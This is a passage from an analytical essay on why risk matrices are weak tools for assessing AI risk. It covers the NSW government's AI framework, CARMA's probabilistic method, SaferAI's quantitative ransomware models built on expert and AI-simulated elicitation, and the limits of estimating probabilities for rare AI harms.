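The main argument for grids is convenience. Koessler and Schuett describe them as easy to use and clear enough to help a company explain risks to its leadership and auditors. A grid also lets a company compare catastrophic risks with financial or reputational ones in a single assessment. Gipiškis and colleagues say that qualitative assessment in general can provide some insight when measurement isn't feasible.

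These are good reasons to use a grid for a first discussion or a rough sort. The argument from missing probabilities is weaker, because a rater who calls a risk "rare" has still made a vague probability estimate. If no one can tell whether the chance is 1% or one in a million, placing the risk in the bottom row hides that uncertainty.

This AI literature rarely cites Cox. Koessler and Schuett's discussion of matrices relies heavily on IEC 31010:2019, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, and doesn't cite him. The entry on matrices by Gipiškis and colleagues doesn't cite him either. That may explain why neither work mentions rank reversal.

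The Australian state of New South Wales moved away from likelihood-versus-impact methods for AI for reasons that overlap with Cox's fourth charge, ambiguous inputs. *Building Trust in Government AI*, by CSIRO, the national science agency that helped with the redesign, describes existing AI risk assessments as slow, dependent on expert interpretation and sometimes inconsistent across similar uses. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that the state's Office for AI said the new framework replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments". The article adds that the framework could cut evaluation times from days to under half an hour. Grids may save less time than they seem to, because agreeing on a cell can take much longer than choosing one.

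The new framework separates intrinsic risks, which exist whether a person, ordinary software or AI does the task, from risks that come from the system's design. Uses that inherently involve health, safety or fundamental rights, or that could cause irreversible harm, count as high-risk by default, so an official can't make an irreversible harm look minor by calling it rare. This increases range compression, because likely and very unlikely harms of this kind start with the same high rating. Further rules flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress, and a cumulative score provides a cross-check.

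CSIRO reports that the team tested the framework on more than 2,400 AI uses and that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. The team used 20 of the uses as reference cases, drawn from real government projects, examples in the EU AI Act and documented incidents, to check whether the framework recognised known high, medium and low risks. CSIRO gives no error rates. Agreement with existing categories also can't show whether the framework ranks risks by expected harm, which is the test Cox applied to matrices.

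## Quantitative alternatives and how well they work for AI

Cox's third criticism is that a manager can't tell where to spend money from a risk matrix alone, even if it ranks every risk correctly. This applies to any ranked list of risks, because the benefit of spending depends on how much of a risk a measure removes as well as on how large the risk is.

Suppose risk A has an expected loss of 100 and risk B has an expected loss of 40. One measure removes 10% of A, and another, at the same cost, removes 90% of B. A grid that ranks the risks correctly puts A first, but spending on A reduces expected loss by only 10, while spending on B reduces it by 36.

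Measures can also affect several risks at once. Suppose a third measure at the same price removes 8% of the expected loss from A and 75% of that from B. It is only second best against each risk, but it prevents 8 + 30 = 38 in total, more than either of the others. A grid can't show this because its cells contain only risks. The manager needs a numerical expected loss for each risk and an estimate of how much each measure would reduce it.

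### From categories to a loss curve

Krisper wants organisations to replace matrices with a method taken partly from Douglas Hubbard, co-author with Richard Seiersen of *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. Estimators give a plausible range for each input instead of choosing a category. A computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from those ranges many times. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. The organisation compares this curve with the losses it is willing to risk.

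Here is an example with invented numbers. A company worries that criminals will use AI-cloned voices to trick its staff into making payments and AI-written malware to steal its customers' data.

| | Payment fraud | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening in a year | 4% to 8% | 2% to 4% |
| Loss if it happens (90% range) | $1m to $4m | $300,000 to $30m |

Both risks belong in the same cell of a grid with order-of-magnitude bands, the one for a yearly chance of 1% to 10% and a loss of $1m to $10m. To separate them, the computer simulates a year by picking a chance from the range and deciding at random whether the event happens. If it does, the computer draws a loss. We assume that every chance in the range is equally likely and that losses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 5% of them below the range and 5% above it. The computer repeats this for, say, 100,000 years and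 counts how many had losses above each amount. With inputs this simple, we can calculate the results that a long simulation would approach:

| Loss in a year | Payment fraud | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1m | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| Above $5m | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| Above $10m | Less than 0.001% | 0.6% |
| Average yearly loss | $131,000 | $240,000 |

Fraud is more than twice as likely as theft to cost over $1m, but theft is about 12 times as likely to cost over $5m. If the company will accept at most a 0.5% chance of losing more than $10m in a year, only theft exceeds that limit.

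The ranking depends heavily on the ranges, though. If the top of the range for theft were $10m instead of $30m, its average yearly loss would fall to about $92,000, and fraud would become the larger risk. But the company can see which judgement decides the ranking and look for evidence about it. Krisper also admits that with quantitative methods, as with matrices, it is hard to notice when an important factor is missing.

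### CARMA's halfway method

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) keeps a matrix but bases it on much more analysis. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace the sequences of events that lead to harm and give each step a probability. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that there is too little data on novel or very rare AI harms for precise probabilities, so assessors should use coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude.

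The assessor starts with the AI system's features: its capabilities, its knowledge of fields such as biology or cybersecurity, and the tools and environments it can access. The assessor then traces causal pathways forwards from these features to harm, and backwards from parts of society that might be harmed. In one exercise, the assessor raises a single feature to its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed and considers which new harms become possible. The assessor must consider harms the system could cause both by making mistakes and by performing a task very well. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

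*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a final step in which a ten-level matrix combines a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with a likelihood level with defined odds. To estimate the likelihood of a misuse scenario, the assessor multiplies the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do.

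Defining likelihood levels by odds prevents arguments about what "unlikely" means, but the grid can still rank two risks in neighbouring cells in the wrong order, as any logarithmic grid can.

Multiplying the three probabilities compounds their uncertainty. If an assessor can place each one only within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, which covers three tenfold likelihood levels. We calculate that the middle 90% of possible products spans a factor of about 46 if the errors in the three estimates are independent and evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. If the errors all go the same way, for instance because the assessor overrates AI at every stage, the middle 90% spans a factor of about 500. Choosing a single likelihood level hides most of this uncertainty.

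The framework's main advantage over an ordinary grid is therefore its written record of pathways, assumptions and evidence. A reviewer who disagrees with a rating can find the step that produced it.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, uses a quantitative model instead of a risk matrix. It estimates how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to succeed and how much damage it does, first without AI and then with it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of attack, chosen by combining types of attacker, target and technique.

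One of the nine is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand money. The estimate without AI is 10 gangs × 200 attacks per gang per year × a 6.4% chance of success × about $0.8m in damage, or $102m a year. The appendix explains where each figure comes from. For the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues derived 150 from the staff time available, 350 from known successes and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, but a reader who finds 400 more convincing can double the total.

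The model calculates an attack's chance of success from its steps, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and copying the data. These steps follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and the model multiplies the results, so small changes to every step can have a large effect. By our calculation, an attack with nine steps that each have a 74% chance of success works about 7% of the time. At 84% per step, it works about 21% of the time. AI that helps a little with every step could therefore triple the expected damage, but the estimate could also triple because experts are a little too pessimistic about every step.

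To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimated how likely criminals would be to succeed at a given step if their AI could solve that task but nothing harder. They made similar estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The quantity being estimated is sometimes only loosely related to the benchmark. Murray and colleagues tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because it tests encryption, but they acknowledged that neither benchmark really covers negotiating a ransom.

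This is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. The process is slow, and the ransomware model needed 50 such estimates from each person. Only nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, the team relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts.

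The simulation draws a complete set of values from one expert at a time, so that an expert's optimism or pessimism carries through the whole calculation. These are the results for ransomware with the AI-simulated experts:

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8m a year | $103m a year | $1.75bn a year |
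| A model that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30m a year | $196m a year | $2.91bn a year |

The top row's $103m is not comparable to the $102m estimate without AI. The $103m is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whose average is much higher, while the $102m comes from multiplying single best guesses. When the team compared averages, it found that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

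In the top row, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, a wider range than a single matrix cell covers when both axes have order-of-magnitude bands. Quantifying the risk shows this uncertainty, which a coloured cell would have hidden, but does not reduce it.

The true uncertainty is probably larger still. The human experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, and some of their estimates of how much AI increases the risk were more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups gave similar probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method handles extreme losses poorly. The ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not a loss exceedance curve, so a single disastrous year could cost far more than the 95th percentile.

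### Are the probabilities just guesses?

The most obvious objection to quantifying AI risk is that nobody knows the probability of a harm that has never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) largely concedes this. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Anna Katariina Wisakanto of CARMA, so the concession comes from people who favour quantification. It says that the catastrophes in question have not occurred, that records of near misses are poor, and that small changes in assumptions can produce very different results. Some participants thought that a detailed model built on sparse data could give a false sense of accuracy.

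Waiting for data won't solve this, because AI systems change within months. Even if a catastrophe's yearly probability stayed constant, we calculate that it would take about 300 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the probability was below 1%.

Using simulated experts creates another problem, because AI then helps to estimate the danger of AI. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could give biased answers, especially when there is little outside evidence to check them against.

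Defenders reply that a matrix relies on the same guesses but hides them, whereas other people can check explicit numbers. Murray and colleagues tested this by giving one of their expert reviewers 12 probabilities. They had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three, and the reviewer objected to all three. A test with one reviewer is weak evidence, and it shows only that an expert can spot a figure that looks wrong, not that the other nine figures were right.

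In two of the nine cyber scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues looked at the intermediate figures and found two reasons. The simulated experts thought that current AI would hinder some skilled attackers. They had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. The second reason is a flaw in the estimates and is not evidence about crime. With a matrix, the team would have seen only that the risk had moved down a row.

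Explicit forecasts can also be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modelers have to review the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute. This is an advantage for common crimes such as ransomware, although a forecast with a 200-fold range is also quite hard to refute. Testing forecasts this way helps much less with catastrophes, where the aim is to act before any damage appears.

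Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system by breaking the failure into smaller events. Its analysts worked backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it, and forwards from an initial fault through the safety systems that might stop it.

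The study's later history supports both sides. A review committee concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. But the committee endorsed the method of tracing accidents step by step, and nuclear regulators went on to use it widely.

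Risk is harder to quantify for AI than for a nuclear reactor. Engineers can list most of a reactor's parts and measure how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, and criminals change their methods when defences improve. The reactor precedent therefore supports mapping the pathways to harm, but it gives little reason to trust the total risk estimates.

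### What rough numbers can decide

Some decisions can be made without an accurate total. In the ransomware model, a measure that halves criminals' chance of breaking in also halves the expected damage, and better backups that cut the cost of each attack by 30% reduce it by 30%. If the two measures cost the same and criminals don't change their behaviour in response, the first is better whether the total is $9m or $1.75bn a year, because both reductions are proportional to the total.

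Comparing measures that address different risks is harder. In the example at the start of this section, spending on B prevented 3.6 times as much loss as spending on A. It remains the better choice unless the estimates understate A, relative to B, by a factor of more than 3.6. That may be a comfortable margin for well-studied risks, but not for estimates with ranges as wide as SaferAI's.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether the same measures work best in all of them, even if their estimates of the damage differ. That result would be reassuring only if the models were reasonably independent. Models that use the same benchmarks and the same few experts could all be wrong in the same way.

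Enforcing absolute limits is the most demanding use of risk estimates. If a regulator limited expected ransomware damage to $1bn a year, SaferAI's range for the AI of October 2025 would extend both above and below that limit. Most models also cover only a few of the ways harm could happen, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many may work as lower bounds on total risk. A lower bound above the limit would be a good reason to stop, but one below it would not show that the system was safe enough to release. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage, and suggest using the figures to compare risks and set priorities.
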